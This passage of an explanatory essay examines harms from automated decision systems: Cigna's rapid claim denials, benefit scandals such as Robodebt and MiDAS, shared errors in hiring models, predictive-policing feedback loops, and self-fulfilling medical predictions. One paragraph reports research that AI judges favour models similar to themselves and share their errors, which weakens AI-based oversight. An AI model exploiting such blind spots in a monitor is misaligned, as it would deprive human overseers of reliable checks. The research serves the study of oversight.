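In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Spending six minutes on each claim would have taken at least 30,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

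Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the review happens after the test. Lawyers for both sides filed the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025) in one of the lawsuits that followed. In it, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though a fixed matching rule is one in the ordinary sense of the word.

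Quick sign-off made it profitable for Cigna to deny some claims it would otherwise have paid. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had paid many of the cheaper bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list of procedures handled by quick sign-off. It estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is probably less than it would have cost to have a doctor read each file.

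Some of those denials were surely right. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the list, says that it stops payment for unnecessary or even harmful care, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few of the wrong denials would be discovered. One patient who did appeal, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal it said his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

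A Cigna doctor reviewing a PxDx denial could have found van Terheyden's deficiency by opening his file, but someone reviewing nH Predict's estimate might not have been able to tell how fast Frances Walter's shoulder would heal, even after reading her file for an hour.

In March 2025, a judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken the state's unfair-competition law. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026 to certify a class of three million people. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026) gives Cigna until January 11, 2027 to oppose the request.

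### Do reviewers lose their skills?

An institution can hire more reviewers, but they need to be able to do the work without the software. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work through which people learn and practise, but leaves them to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. As a result, people can gradually lose their ability to do the work, which is called deskilling.

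The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out such growths. They compared examinations done without the software before and after the clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

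A drop of six percentage points is large, and it appeared within about three months. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the clinics became busier. They did 795 of the study's examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including 648 without it. Tired doctors might have missed more growths even if their skills had not declined.

Pilots have worked with automation for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually switched off the automation. The pilots had kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks of keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

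It isn't clear how far this loss of skill applies to predictions about people. Colonoscopy and flying give quick feedback, whereas a judge seldom learns how her guesses about defendants turned out, so she may have less forecasting skill to lose. Officials are more likely to lose the skills used to establish the facts of a case. A benefits officer who has spent years approving software's findings may forget how to work out someone's earnings from payslips, and a new officer may never learn. There is little direct evidence on this, and it deserves study, particularly in offices where most of the staff arrived after the software.

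### One fault, thousands of cases

A bad rule in a program harms everyone it applies to, while a bad caseworker harms only the families on her own list. The people affected by the rule may all receive their decision letters in the same month. Three government scandals show how long such a fault can last, though only one involved a predictive model.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that used fixed rules to compare benefit claims with employers' records. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. A claimant who didn't answer in time could receive a finding of fraud, followed by a demand for the money and a penalty of four times the amount. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. The system had made 40,195 of them by itself, and 85% of those were wrong.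 Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

Human involvement may have cut the error rate by about half, although the cases that reached staff could have been different from the start. But a process that could accurately be described as "human-reviewed" was still terrible, because 44 of every 100 people it accused were innocent.

Australia's Robodebt scheme also used a fixed rule. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the welfare department took people's yearly income from the tax office and divided it evenly across the year. A man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other half. His yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme counted A$1,000 of earnings in each fortnight he was on benefits, when he had actually earned nothing, and calculated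 a debt.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff examined about 20,000 income mismatches a year and usually asked employers for the real figures. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week and leaving people to find their own payslips, some years old. The same staff could not have reviewed that many cases properly, but adding reviewers who followed the same instructions would have slowed the process without correcting the debts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

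The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a suspicion score of the kind discussed earlier, produced by a predictive model or something close to one. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the tax authority used a model that learned from past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but couldn't see why they had scored so high.

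The model caused only part of the damage. Other families came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childcare agency. The tax authority also read the law to mean that a parent could lose the whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as failing to pay a minor part of the fees. With a perfect model, more of the parents who made small mistakes would have faced the same ruinous penalty.

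| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed rules | Fixed rule, averaging yearly income | Learned risk score, plus investigations of childcare agencies |
| People affected | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | About 433,000 people | About 26,000 parents by early estimates, and more later |
| Error rate | 85% for the computer alone, 44% with some human involvement | Every debt based on averaging alone lacked a legal basis, though some people owed something | No reliable overall rate |
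| Time until officials stopped or admitted the fault | About two years (2013 to 2015) | About four years (2015 to 2019) | About five years from the first group investigations (2014 to 2019) |
| Who exposed it | Claimants and their lawyers, then the state auditor | Claimants, tribunal members and legal-aid lawyers | A lawyer for the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament |

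Most of the people who exposed the faults were outsiders who saw many cases. A Dutch mother who received a demand for €20,000 could easily think she had filled in a form wrongly. Her lawyer, with dozens of similar clients, had better reason to suspect the tax authority. Insiders sometimes knew as well. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers in Australia's social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging might be unlawful. More time per case would not have helped much there, because the officials who went ahead had already been warned.

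A fault in one central program is easier to undo than thousands of separate human mistakes, because the authority can reverse all its effects at once. In May 2020 the Australian government was able to announce refunds for about 470,000 debts because it could identify the ones that rested on averaging. It would have been much harder to find as many debts that individual officers had got wrong in different ways.

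### When every employer uses the same model

An error can also spread when many organisations buy similar software, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects good applicants 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is one in five.

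Good applicants get two wrong rejections on average in either case, and an employer that audits its own hiring will find the same 20% error rate. The difference is visible only to someone who follows applicants from one employer to the next, which no employer's reviewers can do.

Real employers fall somewhere in between, but even a small overlap in their errors can shut some good applicants out of every firm. Suppose 2% of good applicants have something in their records, such as a long gap for illness, that leads all ten models to reject them, while the models' errors on everyone else are independent. If each employer still wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants overall, about one in fifty can't get a job at any of the ten firms.

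The comparison with independent errors somewhat overstates the effect of software, because human recruiters share prejudices too. Many managers rejected people with career gaps long before they used software to screen applicants, so the real chance of ten rejections was always higher than one in ten million. The question is how much shared models increase that chance.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared model can make hiring worse even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. If one firm hires the top candidate in the shared ranking and another hires the next one down, a mistake in the ranking affects both. If the second firm ranks the candidates itself, it has an independent chance to spot someone the first ranking undervalued. Each firm may still prefer the shared model because it improves that firm's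 own choice, so both can end up worse off than if neither had used it.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) finds more mixed effects. A shared model doesn't change how many jobs there are, so somebody else gets the job that the rejected applicant would have had. In the paper's analysis, employers end up with somewhat weaker candidates, but more applicants get their first choice of employer, because a highly ranked person receives many offers and can pick. The main harm of monoculture is therefore that the same people are rejected repeatedly. Someone who misses out on ten jobs may have to leave the profession, which is a greater harm than the annoyance of ten people who each miss out on one.

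### Evidence of shared errors

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often competing companies' commercial systems made errors on the same inputs. The systems classified text, images and speech, and the comparison covered 11 datasets. All the systems got the same input wrong more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When a company improved its system, it mostly fixed errors on inputs that a competitor already got right, and most of the inputs that every system got wrong stayed that way.

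Language models, which some employers now use to read applications, have similar overlaps in their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. The researchers also found correlated errors in a résumé-screening task, and their simulations of hiring broadly fitted the theory.

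Using a second model to check the first may not make up for a shortage of human reviewers, because both models can make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A second model may still catch some errors, but an office that assumes the two models' errors are independent will expect it to catch far more than it does.

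None of these studies followed real applicants from one employer to another. They show that models share errors, which the argument requires, but nobody knows how many people similar software has shut out of work. The number may be small, since employers set their own criteria even when they buy the same product. Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about many individuals, as the COMPAS data showed, so employers could probably reduce the shared errors without hiring much weaker candidates.

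### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California may produce some of the missing evidence. Workday sells software that many large employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

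Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the case could continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. In July 2025 she extended this to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a set of AI tools that Workday had acquired. Neither 2025 order decided whether the software discriminates, and a court can break up such a group after seeing more evidence.

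Workday told the court that its customers had used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. At six minutes each, reading them would take 110 million hours. An employer can examine its own rejections, but someone would have to compare the records of thousands of employers to find out whether the same people were being rejected everywhere. Mobley could examine only his own hundred or so rejections.

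## When do predictive systems amplify the bias in their own data?

An employer that screens applicants with a faulty model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A police force that sends patrols wherever a faulty model predicts crime may also make the model worse through a feedback loop, because the patrols produce some of the records the model learns from.

A feedback loop can preserve a bias without amplifying it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but 60% of the police records come from the eastern one because officers used to spend more time there. A model trained on those records will send 60% of patrols east. The loop amplifies the bias only if the eastern share then rises, for example to 70% or 80%. Whether it rises depends mainly on who records the crimes and how much crime differs between the districts.

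### The Oakland simulation

In policing, a system forecasts crime from past records, police use the forecast to decide where to patrol, and those patrols produce new records. Much of the concern about this loop comes from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), a study of Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of crime-forecasting software, on police records of drug crime. To find out whether the records were biased, they also estimated drug use without police data, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's.

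By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that policing the areas it flagged would have targeted black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

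In this result, the algorithm reproduced a bias already in the records. Its flags did not affect the records, so there was no feedback loop. To study such a loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, then fed the extra crimes back into it. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted. But Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure themselves, so the simulation does not show whether real patrols find that much extra crime.

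PredPol objected that it doesn't forecast drug crime. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's explanation that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol has also said that it doesn't use arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

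That deals with the complaint about arrests but not the one about drugs. Burglary victims have a reason to call the police, but people who buy cocaine don't usually report it, so officers probably discover most recorded drug crime themselves. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a model relies on crimes that officers discover.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback mathematically as an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in the eastern district and a black ball for each in the western district. Every morning a commander draws a ball at random, sends her only patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is thus both the model's estimate of the east's share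 of crime and the chance that the next patrol goes east.

In the model, patrols discover crime at the true local rate. This assumption favors the police, because it means that no officer is prejudiced or looks harder in one district than in the other.

If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, and the patrol has a 10% chance each day of discovering a crime in either district, then over 1,000 days it will spend about 600 in the east and find 60 crimes, and about 400 in the west and find 40. The urn will now hold 120 red balls and 80 black ones, still 60% red. On average the bias persists without growing. But more data of this kind will never correct it, and an analyst who checks the forecast against the new records will find that both put 60% of crime in the east. If the commander had tossed a coin each morning to choose the district, the patrol would have found about 50 crimes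 in each, and she could have seen that the districts were alike.

Chance can move the final split far from the average, because a few early discoveries can shift it and later patrols then follow. Ensign and colleagues show that the final red share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers. Starting from 60 and 40, the share lands between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cases. Starting from 6 and 4, the range is 30% to 86%. A model that begins with few records can therefore end up with a large bias by chance.

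Now suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in the east and an 8% chance in the west, and the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. Each extra red ball makes an eastern patrol more likely, and eastern patrols are also more productive. On the average path,

red balls = 50 × (black balls / 50)^(10/8)

| Black balls | Red balls | Share of patrols going east |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
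| 500 | about 889 | 64% |
| 5,000 | about 15,800 | 76% |

The east has 10/18 of the crime, or 56%. Its share of the balls passes that figure when the urn holds about 275, and it keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of the district with the higher crime rate tends to 100%, even if the two rates are as close as 11% and 10%.

The proof doesn't specify how long this takes, and it takes a very long time when crime rates are similar. A single patrol would need about 38 years to reach the 64% in the table. A city with 100 patrols a day would reach 64% in under five months but would need about six years to reach 76%. Reaching 99% would take about 4.8 billion recorded crimes in the quieter district alone.

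The feedback loop develops faster if the districts differ more or if the model discards old records, as PredPol does. Discarding records keeps the urn small, so each new discovery has more effect. Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day and used the estimated drug-use rates of the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. The neighbourhood with the higher rate should have received 57% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

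When patrols find offences at different rates in two districts, the urn model exaggerates a real difference. It eventually favours the district with the higher rate, even if the starting numbers favoured the other. But the rate at which patrols find offences isn't the same as the rate at which offences occur. If people in one district drink and argue on the street while people in the other do so at home, patrols will discover more offences in the first, and the loop will favour it even if the true rates are equal.

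A commander who only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would send every patrol to the busier district. Ensign and colleagues instead want a district with 56% of the crime to get 56% of the police. Most people in the other district would presumably agree that having 44% of the crime entitles them to some protection.

### Discounting what patrols find

As a correction, the commander draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new ball only if its colour differs from the colour of the one she drew. If 90% of the balls are red, she discards 90% of the eastern discoveries and 10% of the western ones.

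If she sends out 1,000 patrols when the urn is 90% red, the 900 eastern patrols find 90 crimes, of which she keeps 9. The 100 western patrols find 8, of which she keeps 7.2 on average. The ratio of 9 to 7.2 equals 10 to 8, so the new balls reflect the true rates and pull the urn back towards 56% red.

This throws away more than 80 of the 98 discoveries. She could instead keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of the patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 8/0.1 = 80, the same ratio. Survey statisticians use this kind of weighting when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

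A police force could apply the correction to commercial software without seeing how the software works, because the correction changes only the input. Ensign and colleagues tested this on a simulation of PredPol, using 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right level. The corrected split still fluctuated, but it stayed around the right level.

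To apply the correction, the force has to record which crimes its patrols found and which ones residents reported. Every district also needs some chance of a patrol, because dividing by a share of zero is impossible. A system that patrols only the top-ranked squares fails this condition. If officers in the east stop twice as many people per patrol as officers in the west, the correction leaves that difference in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work when discoveries and reports don't track true crime rates.

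### Residents' reports weaken the loop

Residents can report crimes in either district, wherever the patrol is. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and derive a formula for the long-run split. For rates of 10% and 8%, the formula gives the following results.

| Weight on residents' reports | Weight on patrols' discoveries | Long-run share of patrols going east |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
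| 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 0% | 56%, the correct share |

Even a small weight on reports keeps the split from reaching 100%, and weighting reports and discoveries equally leaves an error of less than three percentage points. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while police on the scene report about 6%. If discoveries had a weight of 6%, the formula would put the split within half a percentage point of the correct one.

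The type of crime therefore matters a great deal. Drug crime belongs near the top of the table and burglary near the bottom. Lum and Isaac's choice of drug crime was close to the worst case, and PredPol's decision to exclude it was a real safeguard.

The formula is probably too reassuring, though. It assumes that residents report crime at the true rate and that patrols don't affect what they report. In the simulations of PredPol itself, the feedback loop seemed to persist even with many reports from residents.

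### When some districts report less

In Bogotá, Colombia, residents' reports are a poor guide to where crime happens. A 2014 survey of about 10,000 people found that the share of crime victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. If two districts with those reporting rates had 100 crimes each, the police would hear of 13 in one and 33 in the other. Even without a feedback loop, the second district would account for 72% of the records but only half of the crimes.

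Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used the survey to simulate six years of crime across the city. They trained a model similar to PredPol's only on the reported crimes and used it to pick 50 one-square-kilometre hot spots a day. Because the crimes were simulated, they could compare the model's choices with the 50 squares that had the most crime, reported or not.

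The wealthy district of Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the survey and the lowest reporting rate. The model gave it only 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, a working-class district where victims reported 28% of crimes, got 126% of the hot spots it should have had. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would mark it as a hot spot. A simple moving average made similar mistakes, which suggests the problem was in the data and not in one algorithm.

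Rich and poor districts alike lost hot spots they should have had, so biased records don't always work against the poor. They may in a city where poorer people report less.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for uneven crime reporting by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. Many districts then got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places, because a district-wide rate can't show which streets the unreported crimes were on. Finding out would take separate surveys of hundreds of small areas.

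*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a cheaper check, which compares each area's records with those of similar areas. An unusual record could mean that residents report crime less often or that crime itself differs there, so an auditor can use the check to decide where to look but not how to correct the data.

The Bogotá simulation left out the effects of patrols, so it can't show whether these errors would grow, and they might even reverse. Akpinar and colleagues cite a Milwaukee study in which people, particularly in black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed black man. If aggressive policing discourages calls, fewer crimes will be recorded in the area, and a model that relies on calls will send fewer patrols to people who may still need them.

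### Baltimore and the older alternative

A police force that gives up predictive software will probably go back to hot-spot policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the places where those crimes cluster. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes predictive policing, at its best, as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which has some of the strongest evidence in criminology behind it. But hot-spot maps also use police records, so they can create the same feedback loop.

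In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on about a year's. An officer had a 50% chance of noticing each crime in her neighbourhood, and crimes that nobody noticed or reported did not enter the data for the next day's forecast. The researchers ran eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the types of crime, and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none.

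PredPol did well on average. It detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and spread patrols most evenly between neighbourhoods in six. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five or six settings, depending on the measure. But its results tended to get worse during the simulation.

| Settings, out of eight, in which inequality grew | PredPol | One-month map | Longer-history map |
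|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's bias also grew faster on most measures, although the racial gap in patrol shares usually grew fastest with the one-month map. By the last day, the longer-history map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues think the fairness ranking might change too if the simulation ran longer.

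The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, but the result is evidence against the common assumption that a feedback loop always works against them.

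The study has some serious weaknesses. It treats Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes, applies the same 40% reporting rate everywhere and ignores any crime that patrols prevent. The 300 days ran from January to October, and the location of crime changes with the seasons. None of the eight settings was a control in which the model received data on every crime, so some of the growth in inequality may not come from the feedback loop. I trust the finding that hot-spot maps also have feedback loops more than the prediction that PredPol would eventually do worse.

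A 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues, which Semsar and colleagues review, tested PredPol's algorithm on simulated crimes spread at random over a map, so there were no real hot spots to find. The algorithm produced hot spots anyway within 48 simulated days, but none appeared when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues object that the police could patrol only ten areas, so the shortage of officers may have caused the clusters as much as the algorithm did.

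### The Los Angeles field trial

Real officers might behave differently from simulated ones. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, uses data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know who or what had picked them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

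The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and the other days. Total arrests in each division didn't rise on algorithm days either, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm better identifying places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

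This is useful evidence against the idea that switching from analysts to this algorithm makes arrests more racially skewed. It doesn't show that the arrests were fair. As the researchers point out, arrests could have been equally biased on both kinds of day. The study also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest. The department has about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and 1.6% are arrests.

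The trial is even less informative about feedback. The algorithm and the analysts worked in the same divisions on alternating days, so any extra crimes that officers recorded on algorithm days could also have influenced the analysts' later maps. Comparing the two groups would then have hidden a loop, because it would have affected both. To detect one, researchers would have to run the algorithm in some areas and keep it out of others for months, then see whether its forecasts drifted from an independent measure of crime. The trial also concerned burglary and car crime, where residents' reports should keep the loop weak, so it can't settle an argument about drug crime.

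### How much do real patrols find?

Every simulation has to assume a rate at which patrols discover crime, and the real rate may be much lower. Akpinar and colleagues cite a field trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols. Officers can record a crime without making an arrest, so they may have added more than four records. But even if one patrol in a hundred added a record, the loop would be far slower than in the Baltimore simulation, where each officer noticed half the crimes around her. The Pittsburgh patrols also coincided with large falls in violent crime. If patrols prevent crime, they reduce the number of records from their area, which counteracts the loop.

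Most of the evidence for amplification comes from simulations. Semsar and colleagues' review of earlier work on particular cities lists simulation studies of Oakland, Indianapolis, Atlanta, Denver and Bogotá, and real-world studies in Los Angeles, Memphis and Kent in England. The simulations aren't fully independent of each other. Ensign and colleagues reused Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, and *FairSense* (2025), a study of how bias develops over time, used the Bogotá set-up, including its artificial crimes.

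The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed the predictions that PredPol had given to police forces, data that Lum and Isaac did not have. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) summarises the results as showing that predictions were often orders of magnitude more frequent in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. This disparity could come from more crime, more reporting of crime or a feedback loop, and the predictions alone can't separate these causes.

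The mathematics leaves little doubt that a feedback loop can occur when a model learns mainly from what patrols discover. Researchers still know little about how often this has happened in real cities or how large the effect was.

### Lenders that learn only from approved borrowers

In lending, a feedback loop arises from missing records. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so it trains its next model only on approved applicants. This is known as the selective labels problem.

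A lender that sees repayment data only for the loans it approves will gradually correct its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken rejections. Suppose it rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20%. Its model puts the risk for market traders at 30%, when it is really 10%, and the risk for taxi drivers at 10%, when it is really 30%. The lender approves the taxi drivers, loses money on them and corrects its estimate. It rejects the market traders, so it never sees them repay, and the next model has no data to correct the 30%.

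Lenders can try to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved and add the guesses to the training data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi (2024) tested such a method on data from a randomised trial that represented all borrowers, including those a lender would normally reject. The method improved the predictions, but Kozodoi concludes that such guesses have only modest potential and that lenders would gain more by correcting how they evaluate their models. A lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would learn whether applicants such as the market traders repay.

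## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

A lender that expects a market trader to default may still lend to him, but at a high interest rate. The larger payments are harder to meet, so the prediction may contribute to his default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction*, and call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome.

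Here the prediction changes the event itself, whereas in the policing loop the main problem was that patrols changed the records of crime. The trader really does default, so even complete and accurate records would show that the lender predicted correctly.

A performative prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely, as when doctors withhold care from a patient they expect to die. It is self-defeating if it makes the outcome less likely, as when a warning leads them to treat a patient in time.

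### A deadly flag and a useful warning

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as unlikely to survive. If doctors treated them all, 30 would survive. But the doctors see the flags and withhold treatment, and only 10 survive. The 20 additional deaths make the model look more accurate, because 90 of the 100 flagged patients die instead of 70.

A second hospital has a model that warns of a treatable complication. Of the 100 patients it flags, 40 would die under ordinary care. Because of the warnings, doctors treat all 100 early, and 15 die. The model looks worse as a result, since 85 of its 100 warnings seem to have been false alarms.

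The table assumes that each hospital also has 100 unflagged patients, whose care doesn't change.

| | Flag that leads doctors to withhold treatment | Warning that leads doctors to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the flagged if doctors ignore the model | 70 | 40 |
| Deaths among the flagged once doctors act on it | 90 | 15 |
| Deaths among the unflagged | 20 | 10 |
| AUC if doctors ignore the model | 0.75 | 0.70 |
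| AUC once doctors act on it | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Effect on patients | 20 more deaths | 25 fewer deaths |

A committee that saw only the AUCs would keep the first model and switch off the second.

### Harmful models that pass their checks

A policy that sounds sensible can cause the first hospital's problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they get no radiotherapy.

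But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre is now treating the patients who gain little from it and refusing the ones who would benefit. The refused patients die even sooner than before, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model still ranks patients well.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment can be the right decision, because a few more weeks of life may not be worth severe side effects. "Harmful" in their paper means only that patients do worse on the outcome the model predicts.

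The main proof covers a deliberately simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before they had the model, doctors treated everyone or no one, and with it they treat only one of the two groups. Care therefore changes for just one group, and the AUC rises only if the gap in outcomes between the groups widens. Whether a wider gap is good for patients depends on which group's care changed.

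| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Doctors treated no one | They treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated no one | They treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

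The radiotherapy centre is in the top row. Patients with slow-growing tumours get the same care as before, so the gap between them and the other patients can only have widened because the others are doing worse. The last row covers the useful warning, where a falling AUC is a good sign. A rising AUC means harm in two of the four rows, and a high AUC on the old data does not guard against harm in any of them. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming unusually large treatment effects.

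Hospitals are more complicated than this. Patients differ in many ways, and doctors were already treating some and not others before they had any model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for checking afterwards whether a hospital did harm by using a model that nobody had tested properly. They don't recommend it for testing new models.

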